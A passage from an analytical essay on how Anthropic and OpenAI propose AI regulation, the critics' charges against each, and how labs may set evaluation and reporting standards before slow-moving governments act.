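Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had already asked in June for the government to have the power to block models. The leaked draft gives Karpf a bit more support, because under it the labs could pay their own evaluators and the government could rarely use its veto.

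OpenAI has faced a different accusation, that it proposes reforms too large for anyone to carry out. According to Goldman, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the company's April 2026 paper on industrial policy "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He seems to have meant that talk of remaking the whole economy can make a company look responsible while nobody passes any rules. He thought that if OpenAI was serious, it should put the industry's political money and lobbying skill behind these ideas.

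Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, credited OpenAI with putting the ideas on paper but told Fortune that the Senate had heard them all in 2023 and 2024. She thought they still lacked a way to be put into practice. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a UN technology office, said OpenAI would have "significant freedom under constraints it has largely helped define". She didn't think this was a reason to dismiss the paper, and agreed that governments were behind.

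The charge of nihilism fits the April paper better than the June blueprint, which covers hiring rules, funding, deadlines and audits. Congress could turn much of the blueprint into a bill. The charge also partly fits OpenAI's November essay on limiting superintelligence, which names no government body to enforce the limits.

OpenAI answers the critics by saying that democratic governments, and "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules. Its blueprint also says that Congress should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law", which sounds like a direct reply to Stigler. To avoid this, it would limit the mandatory evaluation to the most capable systems. But under OpenAI's plan the developer makes every decision about release, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that governments must decide.

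In his November essay, Amodei answered that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms supports this claim. Amodei also admitted that leading the field makes everyone go faster, which is the main drawback of Anthropic's strategy.

### Planning for a government that arrives late

Both explanations assume that the labs expect governments to act in time, but the labs may not expect this. Amodei began his June essay by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He worried that even the early steps policymakers were taking were at least a year behind the technology.

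A lab that believes this would do what it can by itself and ask governments to adopt it later. Amodei's September plan fits this well. Anthropic invited embedded evaluators immediately because it could do that alone, and it asked for the cooperation of other labs and some government help, which it needed to limit the pace of development.

In November Amodei also described a way to change the industry without government action, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell those companies why. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice. A rival might publish a safety report to attract a good researcher, but it is unlikely to delay its next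 model by three months.

OpenAI's blueprint also fits this explanation, because it lets the lab go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. That clause may just be good drafting, since agencies do miss deadlines, but OpenAI could have asked for an extension instead when CAISI is short of staff.

If the labs expect to act alone, they would probably take some steps that set them back before a law requires them, but only if they can bear the loss while their rivals race. In the two-lab example, a lab that slows down alone gets 1 instead of 2. A worried lab might accept a small part of that loss, but probably not all of it. Anthropic's 14-day wait looks like this kind of compromise, since it is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants for everyone.

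A lab that doesn't expect a government agency to be ready in time can contribute to the delay, because it has less reason to support the agency's funding or accept its early mistakes. The agency then takes longer to become useful, and the lab can cite the delay as evidence that its prediction was right.

If a government acts late, the labs will already have chosen the evaluators, written the tests and agreed on how to report incidents. The government will probably adopt most of this, because starting again could take years. Some of it may be very good, since the labs know their systems better than anyone else. But officials will be less able to tell which parts protect the public and which mainly suit the labs, because they won't have developed any tests of their own to compare with the labs' tests.
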